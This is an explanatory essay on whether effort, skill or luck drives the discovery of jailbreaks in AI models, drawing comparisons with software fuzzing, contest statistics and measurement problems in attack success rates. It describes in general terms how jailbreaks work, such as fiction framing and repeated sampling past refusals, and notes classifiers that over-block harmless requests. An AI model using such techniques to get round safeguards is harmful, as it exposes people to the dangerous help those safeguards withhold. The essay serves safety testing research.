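# Search effort versus skill in finding jailbreaks and other model vulnerabilities

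## What jailbreaks are and what counts as finding one

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as giving detailed help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The name comes from unlocking an iPhone's operating system to reach features that Apple had closed off. AI companies, governments and academics all look for jailbreaks, since a developer can fix only the flaws it knows about. Some searchers are specialists who spend weeks on one model, and others are members of the public in open competitions. Programs now also search, making thousands of attempts unattended. How a developer should spend its safety testing budget depends partly on how much of what all these searches find comes from skill, effort or luck.

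### How a model refuses, and what surrounds it

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, some of which contains hazardous knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by showing it requests paired with good replies, or by scoring the replies it produces, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that it will probably refuse harmful requests. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) proposes treating refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a tool for testing it. Fine-tuning makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model draws each word or word fragment from a list of weighted possibilities. The same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

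Developers therefore put further barriers around the model. One is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this over-blocking the safety margin. The margin causes needless refusals for honest users, but it also means that an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifiers tends to get through only with harmless requests. OpenAI also works in layers, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists as the model's own alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

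Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests with little change. Developers worry about this kind most because serious harm usually takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

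Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions to make an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) act against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

### The searchers, and a developer's budget

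Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term by the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union, and AI companies apply it to activities that have little in common. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red-teaming, in which people write the attacks, from automated red-teaming, in which other models or templates generate them. OpenAI combines the two.

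A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer automatically runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and records the ones that make it misbehave. It can work with almost no information about the program, which makes it a useful reference point for what effort alone can achieve.

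Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on finding flaws before a release. If people find flaws mainly by insight, the money should go to a few very good attackers and the time they need. If coverage (the share of possible inputs, behaviours or flaws that a search has reached) matters most, the money should go to computing time and a large number of attempts. If luck plays a large part, the developer should pay for several independent searches and put little trust in any one that finds nothing. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of four leading models could be reliably jailbroken for under $300 each, while the other two held up under identical conditions.

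### Successes, broken scenarios and distinct flaws

Comparing the roles of search effort and skill requires a way to count what a search has found. The usual measure is the attack success rate. In its simplest form, this is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, where an attempt is one attack tried once on one model.

In a hypothetical test, a developer writes 50 scenarios, each a request the model should refuse, and pays Team A to make 200 attempts at each, or 10,000 in all. Team A succeeds 1,200 times, across 30 of the scenarios. Engineers read the successes and conclude that 1,140 exploit one weakness (for example, the model complies more readily when a request is framed as fiction), 57 exploit a second and 3 exploit a third. Team A therefore has 1,200 successes, 30 broken scenarios and 3 distinct flaws, where a distinct flaw is an underlying weakness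 rather than one of the many inputs that exploit it. Team B makes the same number of attempts at the same scenarios but gets different results.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successes | 1,200 | 300 |
| Attack success rate | 12% | 3% |
| Broken scenarios, of 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Distinct flaws | 3 | 7 |

Team A's success rate is four times Team B's, but Team B found more than twice as many distinct flaws, so a developer who wants a list of things to repair should prefer Team B. The choice of count also affects how effective a repair appears. If the developer fixes Team A's most common flaw and the fix holds, successes drop by 95 per cent, from 1,200 to 60, but two of the three flaws remain open. The flaw behind only 3 successes may be the most dangerous one, because a flaw's frequency has no fixed relation to the harm it allows. At 3 successes per 10,000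 attempts, a team that made 1,000 similar attempts would also miss it about 74 per cent of the time.

In practice, searches concentrate in a few areas. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the adversarial dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of technique. One family, based on impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51 per cent of the total, though a family of techniques corresponds only roughly to a flaw. Feffer and colleagues describe one reason for this concentration, which is that testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

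Published success rates often conflate these counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because most studies report the share of goals met (broken scenarios, in the terms used here), not the share of attacks that worked. They criticise a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89 per cent for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31 per cent for a rival. Huang's method drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival drew only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would yield at least one success in 392 independent draws about 98 per cent of the time, so the two figures measure different things.

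The scenario itself can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from another published test set and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy.

For attacks that come in many variants, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting "union coverage", the share of scenarios that at least one variant breaks, alongside the best variant's success rate and the average. If five variants each break 10 of 50 scenarios, each scores 20 per cent, but together they could cover anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on how much they overlap. Union coverage therefore measures exposure better than the other two figures, but it counts scenarios rather than flaws, and five variants that together break every scenario might all exploit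 the same flaw.

### Why a model's flaw is harder to count than a software bug

Engineers can usually trace a software bug to a particular line of code. They group crash reports by that line, and once somebody corrects it, every input that triggered the crash stops doing so. A jailbreak can't be traced to a line in this way, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting at once. People therefore sort jailbreaks by what the inputs look like, even though two inputs that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness.

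Repairs do not settle the matter either. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure does not show how many similar techniques the classifier blocks, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the underlying flaw or blocked only one way to exploit it. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

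Randomness also makes it harder to say what counts as finding a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised forbidden requests to a small open model, Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods recorded a success. They then collected 100 replies to each request, with the wording unchanged. A keyword check found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80 per cent and a stricter AI judge for 50 per cent, while a rough reading by hand gave about 42 per cent. The model is old and weak by current standards, so the percentages do not carry over to leading systems, but the same counting problem applies to them. If 50 undisguised requests each work once in a hundred tries, it is unclear whether they expose one flaw, 50 flaws or just a safeguard that works some of the time.

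The same experiments show that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack on three small models that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent by keywords, 62.7 per cent by the trained classifier and 2.7 per cent by the stricter judge. The keyword check counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and for one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

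Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for one attempt per request. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected reported rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Two systems with the same true rate of 50 per cent can be reported at 60 and 46 per cent by a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both, because it overcounts successes on the first and undercounts them on the second. Judge errors distort the results more when safeguards are strong. If the true rate is 2 per cent, and the judge catches 95 per cent of real successes but wrongly passes 5 per cent of failures, the formula gives a reported rate of 6.8 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false. Leading models now have similarly low rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety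 tests, puts the chance that a single attempt draws out help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At such rates, somebody has to check each reported success before counting flaws.

Sometimes people agree on what a model did and still dispute whether it was a jailbreak. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same, and it called the case borderline. The security researcher Katie Moussouris rejected the label altogether, arguing that the request was for ordinary repair work on code. The programmer Simon Willison reported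 her view with approval.

Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). One of Anthropic's worked examples shows that a jailbreak's severity can change over time even if its output doesn't. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output scores 0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

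### Whether more jailbreaks bring more understanding

Rando argues that jailbreak research has turned into a contest for higher success rates. A typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to some method and shows that a variation of it scores five points better. In the invented case, such papers would add to the 1,200 but leave the 3 unchanged. Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a classic kind of memory error in software. After the first well-known account of how to exploit them, the important work introduced fundamentally new attacks or new defences, and the field did not publish hundreds of further examples. Rando also observes that researchers still test robustness with the original version of GCG, a well-known automated attack, rather than its slightly improved successors.

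Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work trains people and builds up knowledge from which a breakthrough may come. Rando largely grants this. A better reply is that variants help engineers identify a flaw. They cannot look it up in a line of code, so they have to infer it from the inputs that exploit it, and forty related successes show a pattern where a single odd one could be a judge's mistake. A variant that works on the first try, when its predecessor needed fifty, exposes no new flaw, but it lets people with less patience or talent exploit the old one. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak higher if it works without skilled prompting and many retries, and higher again if a newcomer can obtain it without specialist knowledge. Rando's complaint still applies to papers that report a better success rate without saying how many attempts it took.

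## Effort, skill and luck defined, and how to tell them apart

Some elementary probability helps to tell a skilled attacker from a merely persistent one.

### One flaw

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer one forbidden request, and each attempt succeeds with the same chance p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

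1 − (1 − p)^n.

Effort is the number of attempts, n, and skill is whatever raises p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. Luck is the spread in results among searchers with the same n and p.

An expert with a p of 1 per cent who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and so does an amateur with a p of 0.1 per cent who makes 1,000. If both succeed, you can't tell from the outcome alone which one is the expert. Luck also matters a great deal, even in this simple case. More than a third of experts with the same p would fail in all 100 attempts. About one in twenty would succeed within the first five, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after nearly 300.

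When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n × p, so a searcher whose p is a tenth as large needs ten times as many attempts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each attempt. If an expert's attempt costs $20 in salary and an automated attempt costs 10 cents (both figures are invented), the expert's 100 attempts cost $2,000 and the program's 1,000 cost $100, for the same 63 per cent chance of success.

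The formula assumes one fixed p, but p varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues drew repeated replies from two small Llama 2 models while varying settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate per reply stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies still rose with temperature, because more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one. To see how the same average can give different results, suppose p averages 20 per cent across a set of requests. If a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, 49 tries at each will break 20 per cent of them, whereas if every request works a fifth of the time, 49 tries at each will break practically all of them. A mixture of easy and hard requests is also one reason success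 over repeated attempts can follow a power law, which climbs more slowly than the formula for a single request.

### Efficiency and reach

Skill takes two forms, efficiency and reach. A searcher is more efficient if their p is higher than other people's for a flaw that everyone could find eventually. A searcher has greater reach if their p is above zero for a flaw where other people's p is zero. More attempts can make up for lower efficiency but not for a lack of reach, because the formula gives zero for every n when p is zero.

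*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) draws much the same distinction for fuzzers, using statistics that ecologists use to survey species. It measures a fuzzer's efficiency by its discoveries per input and its effectiveness by how much there is to discover among the inputs it can generate. A fuzzer that generates only short inputs can't trigger a vulnerability that needs a long one, however many days it runs.

Google (2024) reported a case of this from its fuzzing of open-source software. A fuzzer needs a small piece of code, called a fuzz target, to feed inputs to part of a program. Google automatically extended its fuzzing to code that earlier targets had missed, and found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that fuzzers had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written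 targets could not have found it.

It is usually harder to tell whether p is zero or very small. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's account as relayed by PiunikaWeb (2026). Those tools may have been unable to detect the flaw. But if each run had a one in ten million chance of catching it, five million runs would still miss it about 61 per cent of the time. The difference often doesn't matter for planning, because a developer who can make only a million attempts may as well treat a p of one in a billion as zero.

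### Many flaws

A real model has many flaws, some much easier to find than others. If p_i is the chance that one attempt exposes flaw i, the expected number of distinct flaws found in n attempts is the sum, over all the flaws, of

1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

A hypothetical model has ten flaws. For an ordinary searcher, p_i is 1 per cent for three of them, 0.1 per cent for another three, 0.01 per cent for three more and zero for the tenth. A more efficient searcher has ten times the chance of finding each of the first nine but also can't find the tenth.

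| Attempts | Flaws found by the ordinary searcher | Flaws found by the efficient searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Until the findable flaws run low, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about three flaws, which is roughly the logarithmic discovery curve seen in fuzzing. The efficient searcher is always one row ahead, and the ordinary searcher can catch up by making ten times as many attempts. A third searcher, a specialist, can find only the tenth flaw, with a 1 per cent chance per attempt. After 100 attempts the specialist has found 0.63 flaws on average and ranks last by number of finds, despite being the only one of the three worth hiring to find that flaw.

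The sum assumes that the p_i stay constant during the search. Many fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by keeping inputs that produced new behaviour and trying variations on them. Böhme ran such a fuzzer on an image library and predicted from the first ten minutes that it would have exercised 71.7 per cent of the code after fifteen. It reached 83.3 per cent. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects more generally to using species statistics for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashing inputs exploit the same vulnerability, and because a program's outputs are not statistically independent. It is even harder to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

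### Four awkward cases

Suppose an expert spends a week writing a search program, which then makes 50,000 attempts overnight and breaks the model. The attempts are effort, but the program's p and the range of inputs it can generate come from the expert's skill. The developer would need to pay for that skill only once if the program worked just as well when somebody else ran it, but would have to keep paying if the expert had to steer it every night.

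A novice who copies a published attack may have as high a p as the person who invented it, and would then count as equally skilled by the definition above. That definition works for a developer estimating exposure, because the novice can break the model that easily, but not for one deciding whom to hire. Once the developer blocks the published attack, the novice's p falls to almost nothing, while the inventor may come up with another attack.

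A persistent amateur starts with a low p and has a large n, but p may rise with practice. If the last 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed much more often than the first 200 did on targets of similar difficulty, the amateur has become more skilled, and a single average p would hide that change.

If p is 0.1 per cent, about ten out of 10,000 amateurs would succeed on their first try, so a first-try success may be luck. Sending the same input again helps explain the result. If it works once in 100 repeats, the model happened to produce an unusual reply. If it works 80 times in 100, the attacker has found a dependable weakness, but repeats test only the input, so they can't show whether the attacker found it through skill or by chance.

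### Why a short list of winners proves little

In a contest with 1,000 equally skilled players, each with a 1 per cent chance of breaking the hardest model, about ten would succeed, give or take three. These ten would be no more skilled than the other 990, but the organisers might still interview them about their methods and offer them jobs. If the contest ran again, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of the ten would succeed again.

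Scoreboards have the same problem. If the 1,000 players are equally skilled and each makes 100 attempts, with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, about 37 per cent of them will score nothing. The 8 per cent with three or more successes will hold about 26 per cent of all successes.

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for 8,249 venture capital investors. It replaces each deal in their portfolios with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeats this 1,000 times. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to be very successful. The paper also calculates what the best, second-best and every lower-ranked portfolio should achieve by chance, and even the top investors did not beat the figure for their rank. It measures success by how much a company raised in its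 next funding round relative to the current one, which is only a rough stand-in for an investor's profit.

The organiser of a jailbreaking contest could do something similar with the logs. They would keep each player's number of attempts and choice of targets, draw each result at random using the target's average success rate, and see how many successes the simulated leader tends to get. If the real leader has far more successes than that, effort, choice of target and luck don't fully explain the result.

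In a large field, the winner can be mediocre even when skill differs a lot. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate forecaster usually scored better. But when the field included near-perfect forecasters, the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many middling ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. The effect was weaker when the whole field was less accurate, and Aldous cautions that sports, where mistakes usually lose points, don't work this way.

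Counting jailbreaks is closer to basketball than to forecasting, so the paradox probably doesn't carry over in full. But if skilled players are rare, most high scorers can still be ordinary players. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 players have a p of 2 per cent and the other 990 have a p of 1 per cent, again with 100 attempts each. A player who scores six or more then has about a three in four chance of being one of the 990.

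### Tests that do discriminate

One rule of thumb for spotting skill is to ask whether you can lose on purpose. It comes from the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, author of *The Success Equation* (reviewed in *strategy+business*). Anyone can fail to jailbreak a model on purpose, so skill plays some part. The rule doesn't tell a developer how much, but the tests below give a better idea.

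Measuring success per attempt controls for effort, as long as everyone counts attempts the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose players could try an attack in a chat before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of chats but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Neither count would include practice on a private copy of a model.

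The comparison also needs many attempts. If one player has a p of 2 per cent and another 1 per cent, and each makes 100 attempts, the weaker player comes out ahead 18 per cent of the time and ties another 21 per cent. With 1,000 attempts each, the weaker player comes out ahead only about 3 per cent of the time. The same is true of forecasting contests. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 points still has a 16 per cent chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance over 400. MacKay won his own department's World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010 by only a tenth of the margin he thinks would show he was the best forecaster, and he attributes the win to luck.

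Another test is whether success repeats on new tasks, since people who were only lucky should fall back to the average. Research on careers uses this test. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) models a work's impact as a combination of a stable personal factor and luck that is new for each work. The personal factor corresponds to skill, and the number of works corresponds to effort, because each work is another chance at a big hit. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, divided each programmer's works at random into two halves and compared the average impact of each half. The correlation was 0.29 among programmers with at least three works and 0.53 among those with at least ten. Some programmers did reliably better than others, but it took a long record to see this clearly.

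A stable advantage can come from something other than ability. Ibrahim and Zaki note that their personal factor also includes visibility and position on the platform. A red-teamer might similarly keep winning because of early access to models or a private collection of old attacks. In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, the personal factor accounts for only about a fifth of the tendency for one high-impact work to predict the next. They attribute the rest to momentum, where a success helps the next works for a while, though the split changed a lot depending on how they handled a gap in the data. Unequal effort can also produce repeated success. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in which a third of the 217 active players solved all 11 challenges. Luck is an unlikely explanation unless the challenges were easy, but effort could be one, because players could spend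 as long as they liked.

Giving each method the same number of tries controls for unequal effort. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83 per cent of them. An earlier study, with about as many tries, had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. On this old model, at least, plain repetition did about as well as the best jailbreak method. A new attack should have to beat that baseline.

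The result also depends on whether the organiser gives each side the same number of attempts or the same budget. With the invented figures above, the expert is ten times as likely as the program to succeed on each attempt, but if each has $2,000 to spend, the expert can expect one success and the program twenty.

A player's success rate also depends on the target. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against the strongest model to 8.5 per cent against the weakest. A player who stuck to the weakest model could look 17 times as skilled as an equally good player who stuck to the strongest. The organisers hid the models' names and made the default choice effectively random, but players could switch. Assigning targets at random and not letting players switch would remove the problem.

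These comparisons mostly measure efficiency. To show reach, a searcher has to find a flaw that others missed despite many attempts at the same target. If 3,000 attempts by other people all fail, their p is probably below 0.1 per cent, though it may not be zero.

How much skill seems to matter also depends on who takes part. *Ludometrics* (2018) treats a game as one of skill to the extent that knowing who is playing helps to predict the result, and as one of luck otherwise. By that measure, a contest among equally skilled attackers is pure luck, even if no novice could score a point. Mauboussin discusses a similar effect, the "paradox of skill", in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. A contest open only to experts can therefore make skill look unimportant even though everyone needed it to take part.

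### From "a few people find most flaws" to "skill dominates"

Dziemian and colleagues write that the uneven contributions in their competition suggest that "a small number of skilled participants" had a disproportionate influence. The inference is natural, but concluding from it that skill dominates requires five premises, each open to objection.

1. A few people find most of the flaws. Scoreboards usually count successes, and a count of distinct flaws might reverse the ranking, as it did for Teams A and B.

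2. Those people did not simply make more attempts. Few contests hold effort equal. In the ten-flaw example, the ordinary searcher finds 2.2 flaws with 100 attempts and 7.9 with 10,000, with no change in skill.

3. Their advantage per attempt is too large to be luck. It sometimes is. Among 1,000 equal players with 100 attempts each and a p of 1 per cent, fewer than one contest in 10,000 would produce a player with ten successes. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, and finance researchers have disagreed for years about how to judge them. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that one standard test can miss fund managers with real skill, while another finds skill far too often when there is none. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found that a third method classed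 65 per cent of funds with large true effects as having none. A test that detects no difference between red-teamers is therefore weak evidence that they are equal.

4. The advantage comes from the person's ability. It may instead come from easier targets, a copied attack or early access. Random assignment deals with the targets, and new tasks that block known attacks deal with the copying. Early access is harder to rule out unless everyone starts on the same day.

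5. More attempts could not make up for it. If the advantage is efficiency, they could, and the question becomes one of price. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found signs of real skill among the very best funds once they added costs back, but few funds with enough of it to cover those costs. An expert red-teamer could be in the same position, better than a cheap program on every attempt and still not worth the fee. That would not hold for an expert with reach, but a scoreboard can't identify one unless it also records how many attempts the other players made at the flaws they missed.

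## Blind search in software: what fuzzing shows

Fuzzing is about as close as any method comes to searching by effort alone. Researchers have measured it since the late 1980s, so there is good evidence on how quickly the search slows down and how much skill it still needs.

### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers repeat a simple loop, which Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out as follows.

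1. The user gives the fuzzer some starting inputs, known as seeds. For an image viewer, these might be ordinary image files.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit.
3. It runs the program on the changed input, watches for a failure such as a crash, and notes which parts of the code ran.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the failure and the input that caused it.
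5. If the program doesn't fail but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Then it returns to step 2.

Step 5 makes a large difference. Suppose a program rejects any file with the wrong header, and then any file with the wrong length, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right. A fuzzer that must pass both checks at once needs about a million tries. One that keeps the first input to pass the header check, and then varies only the rest of it, needs about 2,000. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls fuzzers grey-box if they get partial information of this kind, and black-box if they observe only a program's inputs and outputs.

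### Random characters against Unix

The original fuzzer was black-box and had no seeds. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces the idea to a storm, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line added stray characters to the commands, which crashed programs. The researchers then wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and fed streams of up to 100,000 of them to 88 standard programs across seven versions of Unix.

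On each system they tested in full, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's version had been through commercial product testing, but 12 of its 49 programs still failed. One of the most common causes was code that wrote past the end of an array, the same kind of mistake that had recently let the Internet worm spread. The test was crude, since a program that ended normally passed even if its output was nonsense. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the exercise in 1995 and found that every system they could compare had improved, but failure rates were still significant.

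The automatic tests found all but one of the failures in the study. A random string crashed the Unix command shell, and once the researchers understood why, they wrote a second string by hand that made most versions of the shell hang.

Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, had tried a simpler test some years earlier. His colleague Douglas McIlroy, quoted in McVoy (2022), recalled that Ritchie fed a single line of 2,000 characters to every program in a standard directory, and many crashed. Ritchie needed only one attempt per program because he knew which mistake programmers tended to make. In *Has this been discussed on-list?*, McIlroy (2022) grants that random inputs could also find other kinds of error, but still admires how much Ritchie found with one input.

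### The logarithmic discovery curve

Miller and his co-authors could not estimate how many bugs their method had missed. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, looked at the related problem of how many more bugs a fuzzer finds with more computing power. They ran two popular grey-box fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group was 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and they fuzzed each program in four six-hour runs. Another group had 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, and they fuzzed each of these in 20 six-hour runs.

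The researchers simulated the extra machines using the record of a single fuzzer's run. For 64 machines, they divided every time stamp by 64. This treats 64 machines as one machine that is 64 times as fast, with no time lost to coordination, so it gives a lower bound on the computing power actually needed.

Their first result, that more machines find the same bugs proportionally faster, is really an assumption. They calculated the times for 512 machines by dividing one machine's time stamps by 512, which guarantees the result. By that calculation, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in almost six hours.

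The other result is empirical, because it depends on when the fuzzers hit each bug. In a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines adds roughly the same number of new bugs, so each further bug needs exponentially more machines. In Böhme and Falk's example, each extra bug found in 24 hours might require twice as many machines. When they plotted vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained at least 97 per cent of the variation.

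The many-flaw formula from the previous section gives the same curve if flaws are spread evenly across levels of rarity. Suppose a program has 25 flaws in five groups of five. Each flaw in the first group has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up on each attempt, each flaw in the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, with the chance falling tenfold from one group to the next. The table shows how many flaws in each group a search finds on average.

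| Chance per attempt | Found after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All 25 flaws | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.7 |

After n attempts, a search has found nearly all the flaws that are much more common than 1 in n and almost none that are much rarer. Making ten times as many attempts moves that boundary down by one band, which adds five flaws. After 1,000 attempts, finding five more flaws therefore takes another 9,000 attempts, and the five after that take another 90,000. Each additional flaw raises the total number of attempts needed by about 58 per cent.

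The curve depends on this spread. If all 25 flaws had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the search would find on average 2.4 of them in 100 attempts, 15.8 in 1,000 and practically all in 10,000. Böhme and Falk note that their law fails in this case, and also when only one flaw remains. Doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of finding a single rare flaw.

Their evidence on vulnerabilities is limited in a way that matters for jailbreaks. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so they counted broken programs, with at most one bug each. This is closer to counting broken scenarios in a red-teaming test than to counting distinct flaws in one model. Their evidence from within single programs is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the fuzzer has run, and those results are less consistent. For three of the six programs they fuzzed with AFL, the pool of useful inputs did not keep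 growing at a steady rate even with exponentially more machines. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, by contrast, coverage suddenly began to rise faster partway through.

In the 25-flaw example, a fuzzer that is twice as efficient on every flaw finds about 1.5 more flaws, the same gain as doubling the machines, although its owner pays for the improvement only once. Böhme and Falk conclude that building smarter fuzzers is better than buying more machines, and they compare the gains from even a small improvement to compound interest. Their own curve suggests smaller gains, unless the improvement lets the fuzzer find flaws it could not reach before.

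### Where skill enters a blind search

A fuzzer runs without human help, but people choose its target, its starting inputs, the kinds of input it can produce and what counts as a failure.

The choice of target limits what fuzzing can find. Google, for example, extended its fuzzing to code that earlier targets had missed. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, found an example of neglect in the encryption library mbedtls. The library kept growing over 2,247 coverage reports, but the number of lines that the fuzzers ran hardly changed, so a shrinking share of the code was tested. They also cite earlier research in which 61.7 per cent of the obstacles that stalled fuzzers came from the design of the code that passes inputs to the program. Another study they cite tested a method that showed people where to step in, which raised coverage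 by a median of 13 per cent and by as much as 94 per cent.

Good seeds can leave a fuzzer with much less to discover. Many OSS-Fuzz projects supply seeds that already reach so much of the code that fuzzers stop finding anything new soon after they start. Böhme and Falk had to remove these seeds so that their fuzzers would still make discoveries they could measure.

A grammar, such as the rules of a programming language, describes what valid inputs look like. A fuzzer that follows one wastes fewer attempts on inputs that the program rejects immediately. In a comment that Böhme and Falk print, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann argued that the difficulty of a bug is therefore not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. A grammar can move a flaw up several rows in the table.

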